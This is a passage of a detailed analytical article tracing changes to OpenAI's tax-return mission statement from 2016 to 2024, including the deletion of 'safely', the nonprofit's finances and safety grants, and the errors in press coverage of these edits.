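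OpenAI first claimed to limit what the business could do, but later claimed only that the business's activities would not count as the charity's own. Both versions protect the tax exemption. US tax law generally treats a partnership's activities as those of its partners, so a charity in a commercial partnership has a reason to restrict what the partnership does. That reason mostly disappears if the charity holds its interest through a taxable corporation. OpenAI added a corporation to its list of related companies for 2023, which may be the structure it meant. The rule about priority over profits remained in the later version.

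In its returns for 2020, 2021 and 2022, OpenAI listed its for-profit companies and its transactions with them on Schedule R, the attachment for related organizations, but didn't explain there who would get the profits. In 2021, for example, it left the schedule's space for explanations blank. A reader of the three returns could learn from the program description that the company was "capped-profit", but not how the cap worked.

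For 2023, OpenAI used that space to explain that the for-profit subsidiaries capped the profits and economic interests of investors and employees. The nonprofit had "a small investment interest" in return for the assets it originally contributed, and it was entitled to all profits above the cap. OpenAI did not give the size of the cap. It reported that the nonprofit was allocated no income or loss and received no dividends from related organizations in 2023 or 2024, so the nonprofit had not yet received anything from its claim on the profits above the cap.

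OpenAI's 2023 return contains the company's clearest explanation of how investors could profit, and the mission statement on the return's first page includes the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

### The nonprofit's own money

The nonprofit's finances changed completely after 2019. These are the figures that ProPublica extracted:

| Tax year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
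|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $11,237,676 | $2,569,398 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $28,668,228 | $7,129,835 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $51,549,009 | $2,172,385 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $3,332,917 | $30,772,197 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $12,990,543 | $21,263,438 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1,389,564 | $19,885,602 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $1,294,149 | $18,635,938 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $2,866,846 | $21,132,340 |
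| 2024 | $4,433 | $7,775,308 | $14,048,303 |

Donations funded a research lab in 2018, but in 2021 they totaled $3,066, less than one day of the nonprofit's expenses, which were much smaller by then. The only large sum after 2020 was $5 million in 2023, and the public copy of the return does not identify the donor.

By 2024, the nonprofit was a small grant-maker that governed a very large business. Grants made up $7.6 million of its $7.8 million in expenses. About 65% of the grant money went to 14 "Superalignment" grants, named after OpenAI's program on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Nearly all of these grants were to universities. The nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions, less than 1% of its revenue, and the rest was investment income. It paid for the grants mostly out of savings, which at that rate would have run out in about two more years if the 2025 recapitalization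 had not given it a stake in the business.

The phrase was still accurate for the nonprofit, which had no investors, sold nothing, and could give its money away without expecting any back. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois relied on the same distinction in October 2024, when she told the Associated Press that the nonprofit does not engage in commercial activities. She also said that OpenAI's missions and goals had remained constant, although how it carried out its mission had evolved.

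But the nonprofit had financial ties to the business. In the 2024 return, OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent. Related companies paid those eight a total of $971,226 that year, and the nonprofit paid them nothing. Three people on the return's list of current and former directors and officers also had "profits interests" in a related company, meaning they stood to gain if it increased in value. OpenAI did not say which people held them.

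From the 2021 return on, OpenAI wrote that its mission was to *build* general-purpose AI, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The whole statement fit neither the nonprofit, which was not building AI by then, nor the companies that were building it, which had taken billions of dollars from investors.

### A correction or a broken commitment?

The removal was arguably a correction, because the phrase described a charity that did research with donated money, and that charity has existed only in name since 2019. Most people would read the 2023 mission line as a description of OpenAI in general and be misled. The 2024 sentence does not have this problem. OpenAI also deleted almost everything else in the old text, so there is no sign that it singled out the phrase.

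The timing counts against the explanation that OpenAI removed the phrase because it was out of date. If it was out of date, it was so by the 2019 return at the latest, and OpenAI edited the text around it three times without changing it. The 2021 rewrite replaced most of the other wording but kept the phrase. Perhaps nobody thought about it. Or OpenAI may still have considered it true as long as the profit cap existed, because it relied on the cap and the nonprofit's control to keep the need for financial return from constraining it. The 2025 recapitalization ended the cap, and Altman signed the first return without the phrase twenty days later. That fits the second explanation slightly better, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have said which is right.

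The other view is that the phrase was a commitment. OpenAI used it to explain to the IRS, and later to California, why it should be a charity, and donors gave $130.5 million in tax-deductible gifts while it was at the top of the returns. OpenAI then transferred some of the charity's assets to a company with investors. On this view, an organization that raised money on a promise should not treat the promise as a description it can update when its business changes.

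While the phrase was still in the returns, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen cited it in a letter to California's attorney general, quoting it from OpenAI's state registration as the nonprofit's "express purpose". The group argued that the nonprofit might be acting under the effective control of its for-profit subsidiary and asked the attorney general to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution.

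"Express purpose" overstates the legal position. The phrase is in OpenAI's registration form but not in its 2015 certificate of incorporation, which has a more ordinary rule that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Deleting the phrase from a tax return did not change that rule. Still, the letter shows how the phrase was useful. It was a short, public statement by OpenAI that critics could compare with its conduct. They can still quote it from the old returns, but no longer as OpenAI's current mission.

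Both views are partly right. The old wording was misleading by 2023, so OpenAI had good reason to change it. But it could have replaced that wording with a single clause on the mission line, based on what it had already written in Schedule O, saying that the business must put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of maximizing profits.

OpenAI did not mention profit, investors or financial return on the mission lines of its 2024 return. It had already dropped a related claim from its program description, which in the 2022 return said that its related organizations worked "unencumbered by profit incentives". The remaining language on the subject in the 2024 return is in the attachments. *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, describes the new public benefit corporation as a way of "ensuring the company's mission and commercial success advance together". In 2015, OpenAI had presented not needing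 a financial return as an advantage for its mission.

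## Was the word "safely" removed, and what safety wording remains?

OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission lines in its 2024 return. The word had appeared only in the 2022 and 2023 returns, so Gioino was wrong to write that it was in every earlier filing. OpenAI also removed "safe AI technology" in the same edit, a phrase that had been in all eight returns from 2016 to 2023. The 2024 mission lines don't mention safety, but the program description on the same page mentions it repeatedly and includes the phrase "safely benefits humanity".

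### What "safe" and "safely" described

In its filings for 2016 to 2020, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". This wording describes the world as the builder and OpenAI as a helper. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed at this, because it could still have wanted to help even if another company built a dangerous system.

In the 2021 return, the goal became to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". This wording was arguably stricter about safety. OpenAI was now the builder, so "safe" applied to its own products, and a reader could ask whether a particular product was safe. "Responsibly deploy" also set a standard for how OpenAI released its products.

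"Safely" first appeared in OpenAI's return for 2022, where the mission became to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". The word describes how the benefit comes about, which isn't quite the same as the technology being safe. Nuclear power can benefit people safely with the right controls, although the reactor itself is dangerous, and a fairly safe tool can do harm if someone misuses it. "Safely benefits" therefore covers more of what can go wrong after a release, but it doesn't promise that the technology itself is safe. OpenAI kept "safe AI technology" in the next sentence, so the mission covered both ideas for two years.

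OpenAI also made safety more prominent in 2022 by adding "safely" to the first sentence, which begins "OpenAI's mission is". Until then, the safety wording was in the second sentence, among the things OpenAI wanted or had as a goal. Safety is therefore part of the mission in the narrowest sense only in the 2022 and 2023 returns. That may be why "safely" got most of the attention in 2026, although the loss of "safe AI technology", which had remained through four rewrites, was probably the bigger change.

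### The rest of the return

The program description has a different history. This table shows how often "safe", "safely" and "safety" appear in six of the returns. The counts include the mission text only once, although OpenAI prints it on both lines.

| Tax year | Mission lines | Program description |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 7 |
| 2023 | 2 | 3 |
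| 2024 | 0 | 11 |

The 2024 program description has more safety wording than any other in the table, although the mission lines in the same return have none. This is a crude word count, and some of these eleven mentions matter more than others.

In the 2020 return, by contrast, the mission lines mention safe AI, but the program description uses no form of the word "safe". The closest passage covers OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 developers. The 2018 program description, which Siviq reproduces, covers the Charter, a robot hand, a video game competition and testimony to Congress, and doesn't mention safety either.

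OpenAI was doing safety research in those years. In its 2016 return, it listed "building a safety team" among its first accomplishments, according to Siviq. In 2018, its researchers proposed having AI systems debate each other so that a human judge could spot false claims. So the absence of the word from one part of a return, whether the 2018 program description or the 2024 mission lines, is weak evidence about what OpenAI was doing.

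### The clause OpenAI cut a year earlier

OpenAI cut some safety wording before 2024, but from the program description rather than the mission statement. In the 2022 return, it wrote that each related organization was "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission", for example by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit" in research and deployment, "unencumbered by profit incentives".

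In the 2023 return, OpenAI ended the sentence after the word "mission", dropping the principles of safety and the claim about profit incentives. The mission lines at the top of the page were unchanged from the year before and still included "safely" and "safe AI technology". Gioino and Willison compared only the mission lines, so their lists show no change for 2023.

One possible innocent explanation is that OpenAI was shortening the text. The 2023 program description is less than half as long as the 2022 one and omits many other details, such as the names of charities OpenAI had supported and an account of its residency program for researchers. Someone shortening that sentence would naturally stop at the comma. The 2023 description still lists research on the risks of OpenAI's models, including tests of whether they could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.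 It also lists the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

The board had also largely changed by the time OpenAI filed the 2023 return. The old board approved the 2022 return, which was due two days before it removed Altman in November 2023. Five of the six directors in office at his removal had left the board by the end of that month, according to Schedule O of the 2023 return, although Altman later rejoined it. Three of those who left, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove him. However, there is no evidence that any director, old or new, wrote the safety clause or asked for its removal, and an accountant could have done both.

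In its 2022 return, OpenAI stated that its companies had a legal duty that included safety. In the 2023 return, it stated only that they had to pursue the mission, but the mission included the word "safely." In the 2024 return, the companies are still "legally bound" to the mission, but the mission no longer mentions safety. After these two edits, OpenAI no longer reports, directly or through the mission, that its companies have a legal duty specifically about safety.

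OpenAI changed how it described the duty to the IRS and the public, but the duty itself may not have changed, since it would come from the companies' own governing documents. "Uncompromised principles of safety" would also be hard to enforce, because almost every decision about releasing a model involves some compromise.

### What the 2024 return still contains

In the program description of its 2024 return, OpenAI listed five milestones that it had achieved through the for-profit companies. Four of them mention safety:

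- It shared early work on its video model Sora and let experts on misinformation, hateful content and bias test it, as a step towards "safe deployment".
- It formed a Safety and Security Committee.
- It began a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how scientists can use AI safely in laboratories.
- It introduced "deliberative alignment", a method that trains a model on the text of written safety rules. It also published two papers on red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

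The exception is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI made available for free.

The committee is the most substantial item because it belongs to the nonprofit's own board. OpenAI wrote that it formed the "independent" committee in May 2024 to oversee safety and security measures in developing and deploying models. It named director Zico Kolter as chair. Over 90 days, the committee drew up recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, collaboration and a unified safety framework. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit and its related companies adopted them.

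This account omits that Altman was a member of the committee when OpenAI announced it in May 2024. The committee became independent that September, when OpenAI removed him and made Kolter the chair. The return also doesn't mention the committee's powers, although OpenAI announced that month that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

OpenAI introduced the item on the committee by "recognizing the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". Apart from the verb form and a missing "(AI)", this is the opening of the old mission statement. The committee didn't exist in 2023, so OpenAI wrote the item for this return rather than carrying it over from an earlier one. The item gives the old mission as the reason for the new committee, although the new mission is printed near the top of the same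 page. The drafter may have written the program description before a late change to the mission line, or may simply have liked the phrase.

The last sentence of the program description is weaker evidence. It describes the year's work as steps towards "safe, effective, and productive general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits all humanity". OpenAI used the same words in its 2022 and 2023 returns, so they could be boilerplate. But someone edited that sentence for 2024, replacing AI's "broader societal impact" with "broader benefits and impacts", and left "safe" in place.

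In its 2024 return, OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement but added "safety" to the description of its past giving. The 2023 description said that OpenAI had supported charities "focused on technology, economic impact and justice", and OpenAI changed this to "AI research, safety, and economic impact".

### The safety grants

The grants in Schedule I of the 2024 return are better evidence than any of this wording, because each has a recipient and an amount. OpenAI listed 22 grants worth $7,610,333. Sixteen of them, worth $6,260,333 or about 82% of the money, were for alignment or safety research:

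| Purpose in the return | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | 14 | $4,927,000 |
| AI Safety Fund (paid to Meridian Prime) | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Research to ensure AI safety (Center for AI Safety) | 1 | $333,333 |
| Everything else | 6 | $1,350,000 |

The AI Safety Fund is probably the research fund that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced in October 2023. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, received the largest Superalignment grants, $950,000 each. The other six grants went to projects such as AI tutoring in schools, small-scale farming and research on economic opportunity.

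The 2023 return lists only one grant with safety as its stated purpose, $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Several others paid for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Some researchers would count this as alignment work. By that count, the increase in safety spending in 2024 was smaller than it appears from the grants' labels, but still large. The nonprofit spent more on safety research in 2024 than on all its activities in 2021 through 2023 combined.

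That doesn't settle how much OpenAI as a whole cared about safety in 2024. The $6.3 million is small next to the billions of dollars the for-profit companies spent that year, and the return doesn't show how much of their spending went to safety research. OpenAI also disbanded its internal Superalignment team in May 2024, the same month it formed the Safety and Security Committee. The return mentions the committee and the Superalignment grants, but not the team's disbanding.

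### Why critics care more about the mission line

Critics can treat the mission line as a statement of the organization's purpose, in words its board is supposed to have adopted. The program description covers only that year's activities, and the filer chooses which to highlight. An organization has no reason to report its failures there, and OpenAI reported none.

If OpenAI stopped doing safety research tomorrow, its 2024 program description would still be true because it describes 2024, but critics could cite a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" against the company. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, wrote in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that OpenAI seems to have lost its earlier emphasis on building AI safely. Gioino quotes his argument that neither the foundation's mission nor the business's refers explicitly to safety, so "it will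 be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

This argument is good but a bit overstated. A vague phrase in a mission statement gives the public little power over a board. For years, OpenAI took billions from investors while its mission included the phrase about financial return. The Safety and Security Committee is arguably a better way to hold the board to account, since it has a named chair and a specific job. The board could abolish the committee, but OpenAI was also able to delete "safely" from its mission.

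Most people who look up the OpenAI charity will see the thirteen-word mission line, but very few will reach the program description, which mentions safety eleven times. Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, prints the 2024 sentence under the heading "Mission" on its OpenAI page. Siviq shows the mission text near the top of its page for the 2018 return and puts the program description in an appendix of raw data fields.

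Other people can check the program description, for example by confirming whether OpenAI gave Berkeley $950,000. A mission can hardly be false in that way. The program description and the list of grants are the places to look for evidence that OpenAI did safety work in 2024. The mission lines show that OpenAI once told the IRS that safety was part of its purpose and later stopped doing so.

Willison correctly wrote of the 2024 mission statement that "there's no mention of safety any more". Gioino was also right that OpenAI removed all safety language "from its mission statement". But later in her article she wrote that OpenAI removed "all references to safety in the 2025 form", meaning the return it signed in 2025. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the form refers to a safety committee, safety research and sixteen safety grants.

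## Who compiled the edits, and how accurate are their accounts?

Three people did most of the work of documenting the edits in February 2026. Alnoor Ebrahim noticed the new wording, Simon Willison compiled the mission text from all nine returns, and Catherina Gioino published a similar list in Fortune. They quoted the returns almost perfectly. Most of their mistakes are in the surrounding text, and other writers repeated some of these and added their own.

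### How the edits became news

Altman signed the 2024 return on November 17, 2025, and the new wording got little attention for almost three months. Ebrahim noticed it while reviewing the return and wrote about it in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, under a headline beginning *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The article probably appeared in the first half of February 2026, because he mentions investment talks "as of early February 2026" and Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reprinted it on February 17.

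Ebrahim published the 2023 and 2024 returns with the article, so readers could check the change. Both copies appear to have annotations under his name on the page with the Part III mission line and program description. He notes in the article that OpenAI still discusses safety on its website, but doesn't mention that it also does so in the program description, a few lines below the mission line.

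Willison published his post on February 13 and Gioino her article on February 23. Gioino credited Ebrahim as the person who "first noticed the change". Ebrahim wrote only that the change had "largely gone unreported – outside highly specialized outlets", which implies that someone had reported it before him. He didn't name the outlets.

### Who had quoted the mission before

Journalists had quoted OpenAI's old mission before 2026, but from documents other than the Form 990s. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on OpenAI's restructuring using the September 2016 application for tax exemption, which OpenAI had given to the Associated Press. Kelsey Piper of Vox also quoted the phrase about financial return from the application, and Public Citizen quoted it from the California registration. Each document gives the wording on only one date, so neither the journalists nor Public Citizen could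 tell from it that the wording had changed.

The *Not for Private Gain* open letter, which legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees sent to two attorneys general in April 2025, relied on OpenAI's articles of incorporation instead. According to the letter, the charitable purpose in the articles begins "to ensure that artificial general intelligence", the same words that follow "OpenAIs mission is" in the 2024 filing. So critics were quoting much the same wording seven months before Altman signed that return. The similar wording in the articles may also be why OpenAI reported no change of mission in its governing documents when it rewrote the line.

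### How to repeat Willison's work

Willison's method is simple, and anyone comfortable with basic programming tools could repeat it in an afternoon:

1. Open the OpenAI page on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, which lists the returns by year.
2. Copy the text of Part I, line 1 from each return. In the 2022 return this line says only "See Schedule O", so copy the text from that attachment.
3. Save the 2016 text as a file in Git, a program that records successive versions of a file. Each saved version is called a commit and has a date.
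4. Replace the text with the next year's and commit again, continuing to 2024.
5. Upload the result as a Gist, a small shared repository on the website GitHub. Its revisions page compares each version with the one before and marks what somebody deleted or added.

Willison extracted the text and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build a Git history from it. By default, Git would have dated every commit to the day he made it, so he had Claude Code "fake the commit dates" to make the file look as if somebody had edited it over the years. He says so in the post, but a person who opened only the Gist could mistake the dates for OpenAI's.

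Git doesn't normally record a commit when a file hasn't changed. The 2017, 2019 and 2023 texts match the previous year's, so the nine returns produce six versions and five changes.

ProPublica warns that its page may not reflect amended returns. If OpenAI ever corrected a mission line after filing, Willison's history could miss it.

### What the history leaves out

Willison tracked only the mission text. When he wrote "No changes in 2023", he was right about the mission lines, but he missed that OpenAI had cut a safety clause from the program description in that return and changed its answer on access to its governing documents. Adding one file for the program description and another for Schedule O would have shown both changes and taken perhaps an extra hour.

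Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specializes in nonprofits, cautioned that tax forms were not well suited to capturing OpenAI's activities or how far those activities served its charitable mission, according to WTOP, a Washington radio station. This is a problem for anyone using the forms to judge OpenAI's conduct, but it matters less for Willison, who mainly set out to show how one field on the form had changed.

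He also made one very small error in the description of his image of the 2018 edit, where he says that OpenAI deleted "the final two sentences" when it deleted one.

### Gioino's list and her three claims

Gioino's year-by-year list has the same wording as Willison's, apart from punctuation. Her article is less accurate than her list, which contradicts both her claim that "safely" was in every earlier filing and the headline's count of six changes.

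She also wrote that OpenAI had addressed the edit when it announced the restructuring, and quoted it as saying, "We rephrased our mission". But OpenAI had used the short wording in its Charter since 2018, and the quoted passage also describes its plan for achieving the mission in the past tense, so OpenAI was probably referring to that older change. If so, the quotation doesn't explain why OpenAI changed the mission line in the 2024 return.

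The most serious error is Gioino's statement that the 2024 return was the last in which OpenAI claimed to be a tax-exempt nonprofit. The nonprofit filed that return under the name "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc" ("fka" means "formerly known as"). It answered "Yes" when asked whether it was a 501(c)(3) organization, and "No" when asked whether it had liquidated, terminated or dissolved. The business that became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 was already a for-profit company, so it had no charitable exemption to give up.

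The nonprofit is still tax-exempt. Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. After the recapitalization, some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation, a type of charity that usually gets its money from one source and has to follow stricter rules. It would have kept its exemption either way, because private foundations are also 501(c)(3) organizations. The classification matters to anyone following the mission statements because private foundations file Form 990-PF, which has no mission line.

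OpenAI has filed a newer return since the one for 2024. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported on December 4 that The New York Times had obtained the new filing, with figures for the end of 2025. The foundation valued its shares and share rights in the business at about $167 billion, which made it the largest US charity by assets. At the end of 2024, the nonprofit had reported total assets of $14.7 million.

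EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) splits the total into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. Neither article gives the mission statement in the new filing, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has changed it again.

### Did the nonprofit give up three-quarters of its control?

This mistake started with Ebrahim, who is otherwise the most careful of the three. He wrote that because the foundation has a 26% stake in the business, its board "has given up nearly three-quarters of its control". Gioino repeated this as fact, writing that the foundation "ceded 74% control".

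A 26% stake is a share of ownership, not control. Ebrahim writes a few paragraphs later that the foundation appoints every member of the business's board. Taylor also wrote that the foundation controls the business, though as the board's chair he had an interest in saying so.

The figure doesn't measure lost ownership either, since the nonprofit didn't own the whole business before the recapitalization. Ebrahim makes a better argument in the same article, that it is hard to see how the directors could oversee themselves when all but one of them at the time sat on both boards.

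Gioino also went further than Ebrahim on board seats. Ebrahim wrote that OpenAI's 2024 investors wanted a conversion that would let them own uncapped shares and "possibly occupy board seats". Gioino wrote that there were "investors now on the board", which Ebrahim's account doesn't support, and she gave no other source for it.

### The missing apostrophe

Willison quoted the 2016 mission as "OpenAIs goal" and added that the apostrophe "is missing in the original". This is true of the electronic text he used, but a copy of OpenAI's 2022 return on the writer Gwern Branwen's website has "OpenAI's mission", with a curly apostrophe. That copy also has "AI" in curly quotation marks inside the parentheses, where the electronic text of the 2023 return has plain "(AI)".

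That copy seems to be a printout from the accountants' tax software, whose form codes appear at the foot of each page. It is good evidence that somebody typed the apostrophe and that the conversion to an electronic file removed it.

Whether Willison was wrong depends on what counts as the original. If the IRS received the electronic file, the text OpenAI officially filed lacks the apostrophe. The missing apostrophe isn't evidence that OpenAI was careless with its mission statement, though some readers might take it that way.

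Missing apostrophes help show where a quotation came from. Charity Navigator prints "OpenAIs mission", so its text very likely comes from the electronic data. Gioino restored nearly all the apostrophes, but her entry for 2022 and 2023 still has "companys", so she was probably working from the same data.

### How the mistakes spread

Willison wrote that OpenAI "only changed one significant word" in the 2022 return. The next day, the gu-log post *Simon Willison Dug Up OpenAI's Tax Returns* (2026) reported this as "The only change this year was a single word". Dropping "significant" made the claim wrong, because the return also added "(AI)" and changed "the companys goal" to "our goal". gu-log also quoted the mission as "build AI that safely benefits humanity", wording that is not in any return. Willison also shortened the sentence, but he marked the omission with an ellipsis.

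gu-log turned his accurate note on 2023 into the heading "Nothing Changed on Paper", which is wrong because the change was on paper. Its readers would have no reason to check the 2023 return.

*OpenAI's Strategic Pivot*, an article dated February 23, 2026, gives a less accurate account of the 2024 edit. It describes the removal of "safely" as a change "consisting of a single word" that somebody "observed early Monday morning". But OpenAI had replaced almost the whole statement. Altman had signed the return fourteen weeks earlier, and Willison's post, with the full text before and after the edit, had been online for ten days.

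Ebrahim's headline may have encouraged this, since it mentions only the word "safely". In the article, he wrote that OpenAI had removed the word "among other changes", and he also discussed the phrase about financial return.

Some errors came from copying. The reprints of Ebrahim's article in Claims Journal and on his university's site seem to have lost several words where the original linked to documents. The Claims Journal version gives the old mission for "its forms for 2022" without mentioning 2023, and its sentence on when the mission changed reads "as of –", with no year.

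Gioino's list has a similar weakness. Each entry combines the old wording with the new, and apparently only the formatting on Fortune's page shows which words OpenAI deleted. In plain text that formatting disappears, so the 2018 entry still includes the promise to share plans openly, and the 2024 entry begins with a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity".

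## Does the 2024 wording show that OpenAI's priorities changed?

The 2024 wording does not by itself show that OpenAI's priorities changed. OpenAI had used the same sentence in public since 2018 and, according to critics who quote the document, in its certificate of incorporation since 2020. The recapitalization did change how OpenAI ranks profit against its mission, except in decisions about safety, but the evidence for that is in the company's governing documents.

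### The case that profit now comes first

Ebrahim thinks the edit shows that OpenAI now ranks profit above product safety. OpenAI cut "safely" and the phrase about financial return in the same filing, and he points out that the edit coincided with its restructuring into a business more focused on profit. He also cites a report by Platformer, a tech news outlet, that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He considers the deletion newsworthy partly because OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the safety of its products, in which plaintiffs allege psychological manipulation, wrongful death and assisted suicide.

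Ebrahim also expects accountability to be hard to enforce when neither organization's mission mentions safety. A public benefit corporation has to consider interests beyond its shareholders', but its board decides how to weigh them and what to report about the harm the company does. He concludes that OpenAI's board "has apparently abandoned its mission of safety" and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware let this happen.

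The strongest evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed is that it cut both "safely" and the phrase about financial return just as it removed the cap on investors' profits. Either cut alone might have been a routine edit, to trim a repetition or correct something out of date. Both together look like a pattern, but OpenAI cut 54 of the 63 words, so almost any two phrases that a critic cared about would both have been cut.

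Closing a team is usually better evidence of priorities than editing a sentence, because a team has staff and a budget. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, but the return Altman signed six months later still included "safely". The word first appeared in the 2022 return, which was due ten months after Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment. If adding "safely" then didn't show that OpenAI had put safety above profit, deleting it is weak evidence that OpenAI now puts profit first.

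Willison joked about the deletions: "I guess they can finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns!" By OpenAI's own account, "finally" is wrong, because in 2019 it already "intended to make significant profits" for shareholders.

The 2024 sentence is arguably stricter than the old one in one respect, because it doesn't make building AI part of the mission. In an open letter written months before Altman signed the return, Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". From 2021 to 2023, however, OpenAI had told the IRS that its mission was "to build" general-purpose AI. If the mission is only to *ensure* that AGI benefits everyone, OpenAI might fulfil it by not building AGI at all. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project was safety-conscious,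 shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites this promise to argue that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. So someone who worries mainly about a race to build AGI could regard the 2024 edit as an improvement, even though it removed the word "safely".

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained why it changed the mission statement on its tax return. The closest it came is the passage that Gioino quoted as its reply, in which OpenAI wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission. The passage comes from *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, which OpenAI (2024) published on December 27, 2024, ten months before the recapitalization and almost eleven months before Altman signed the return. It is part of a history of the company that lists the rephrasing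 among the events of 2019, next to the creation of the capped-profit company. OpenAI added that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity".

That date is about a year late, because the sentence was already in the Charter in April 2018. Still, the post is good evidence that OpenAI didn't come up with the short mission in 2025.

If the mission changed in 2019, OpenAI went on to sign six returns that gave the IRS a different one. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that its stated goal "was" to advance digital intelligence, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Six weeks earlier, Altman had signed a return that still included the phrase about financial return in OpenAI's current mission.

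OpenAI can fairly claim "the same goal", since every version on the mission lines is about AI benefiting humanity. But the critics' complaint is mostly about the conditions OpenAI used to attach, on money, safety and wide distribution. OpenAI could drop all of these conditions and still keep the goal, and by saying its "approach changed", it more or less concedes that it changed how it pursued the goal.

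Ebrahim quotes a line on safety from OpenAI's website, about advancing AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact in the world", but it is from the same December 2024 post, so it also predates the edit. A better example of OpenAI still talking about safety is the recapitalization announcement, where Taylor listed "building safe and aligned systems" among the things the foundation and the company would work on together.

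### From the Charter to the tax return

OpenAI opened its Charter with the mission sentence, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It then promised to try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI itself. Later that month, Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director (and not the Chris Clark who signed the returns), told Congress that OpenAI's goal was "to ensure that powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI was clearly using this wording by then, but the mission lines of its 2018 return, signed nineteen months after the Charter, still referred to advancing "digital intelligence".

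OpenAI then added the sentence to its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes it from an amended version dated April 23, 2020. The certificate matters more than the Charter because it sets the charity's legal purposes. After that amendment, OpenAI signed at least four returns with mission statements that didn't match the certificate.

By November 2021, OpenAI had already stated its mission to the IRS without the word "safe". The program description in its 2020 return gave the mission as the development of AGI "that benefits humanity", which is close to the 2024 wording, though the mission line on the same page included "safe". Nobody seems to have objected to the omission.

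*Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, an April 2023 agreement for a company related to OpenAI, contains another version of the mission. Its opening notice to investors gives the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity" (OpenAI, 2023). In 2023, then, OpenAI was using three different versions of its mission in its certificate, this agreement and its tax return, and two of them included some form of the word "safe".

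If OpenAI based the 2024 mission line on the Charter, it left out the next sentence, which contains the word "safe". Without the definition of AGI, the first two sentences of the Charter's mission statement total 39 words, fewer than any earlier mission line, so there was room for both. The omission suggests that nobody with a say in the matter insisted on keeping safety in the mission line, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted it removed.

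### Safety duties outside the return

OpenAI accepted written safety duties outside the return three weeks before Altman signed it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), on safety and security issues, directors of the new company must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Both states also tied the company to the Charter, which has "long-term safety" as one of its four principles.

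These duties answer part of Ebrahim's argument about accountability. They specify whose interests directors must ignore, but not how much risk is too much. A director who may consider only whether AGI "benefits all of humanity" could argue in good faith that releasing a risky model quickly would do more good than harm. An explicit reference to safety in the mission would make that argument harder. Before the deal, the online publication Tech Policy Press published a proposal that the company's charter define what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. OpenAI's Charter is more detailed, but Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not put the promise to stop and assist another project into the new company's certificate, which would be necessary to make it legally binding on the company.

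His complaint that the attorneys general let OpenAI abandon safety is weaker. The California Attorney General agreed that the nonprofit would keep its mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation", and that the company's mission would be identical. Altman signed the edited tax return three weeks later, so the regulators had no deletion to approve or block. They could have asked OpenAI to add safety to the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice may have thought it was already there, because it described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". It's unclear whether this paraphrases another part of the certificate or is the department's own interpretation. If it is in the certificate, OpenAI's legal purpose mentions safety and only the short version on the tax form omits it.

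The agreements also make the company's mission harder to change than the mission statement on Form 990. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its mission, and the nonprofit must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting. OpenAI can rewrite the Form 990 statement every November without consulting anyone outside the organization.

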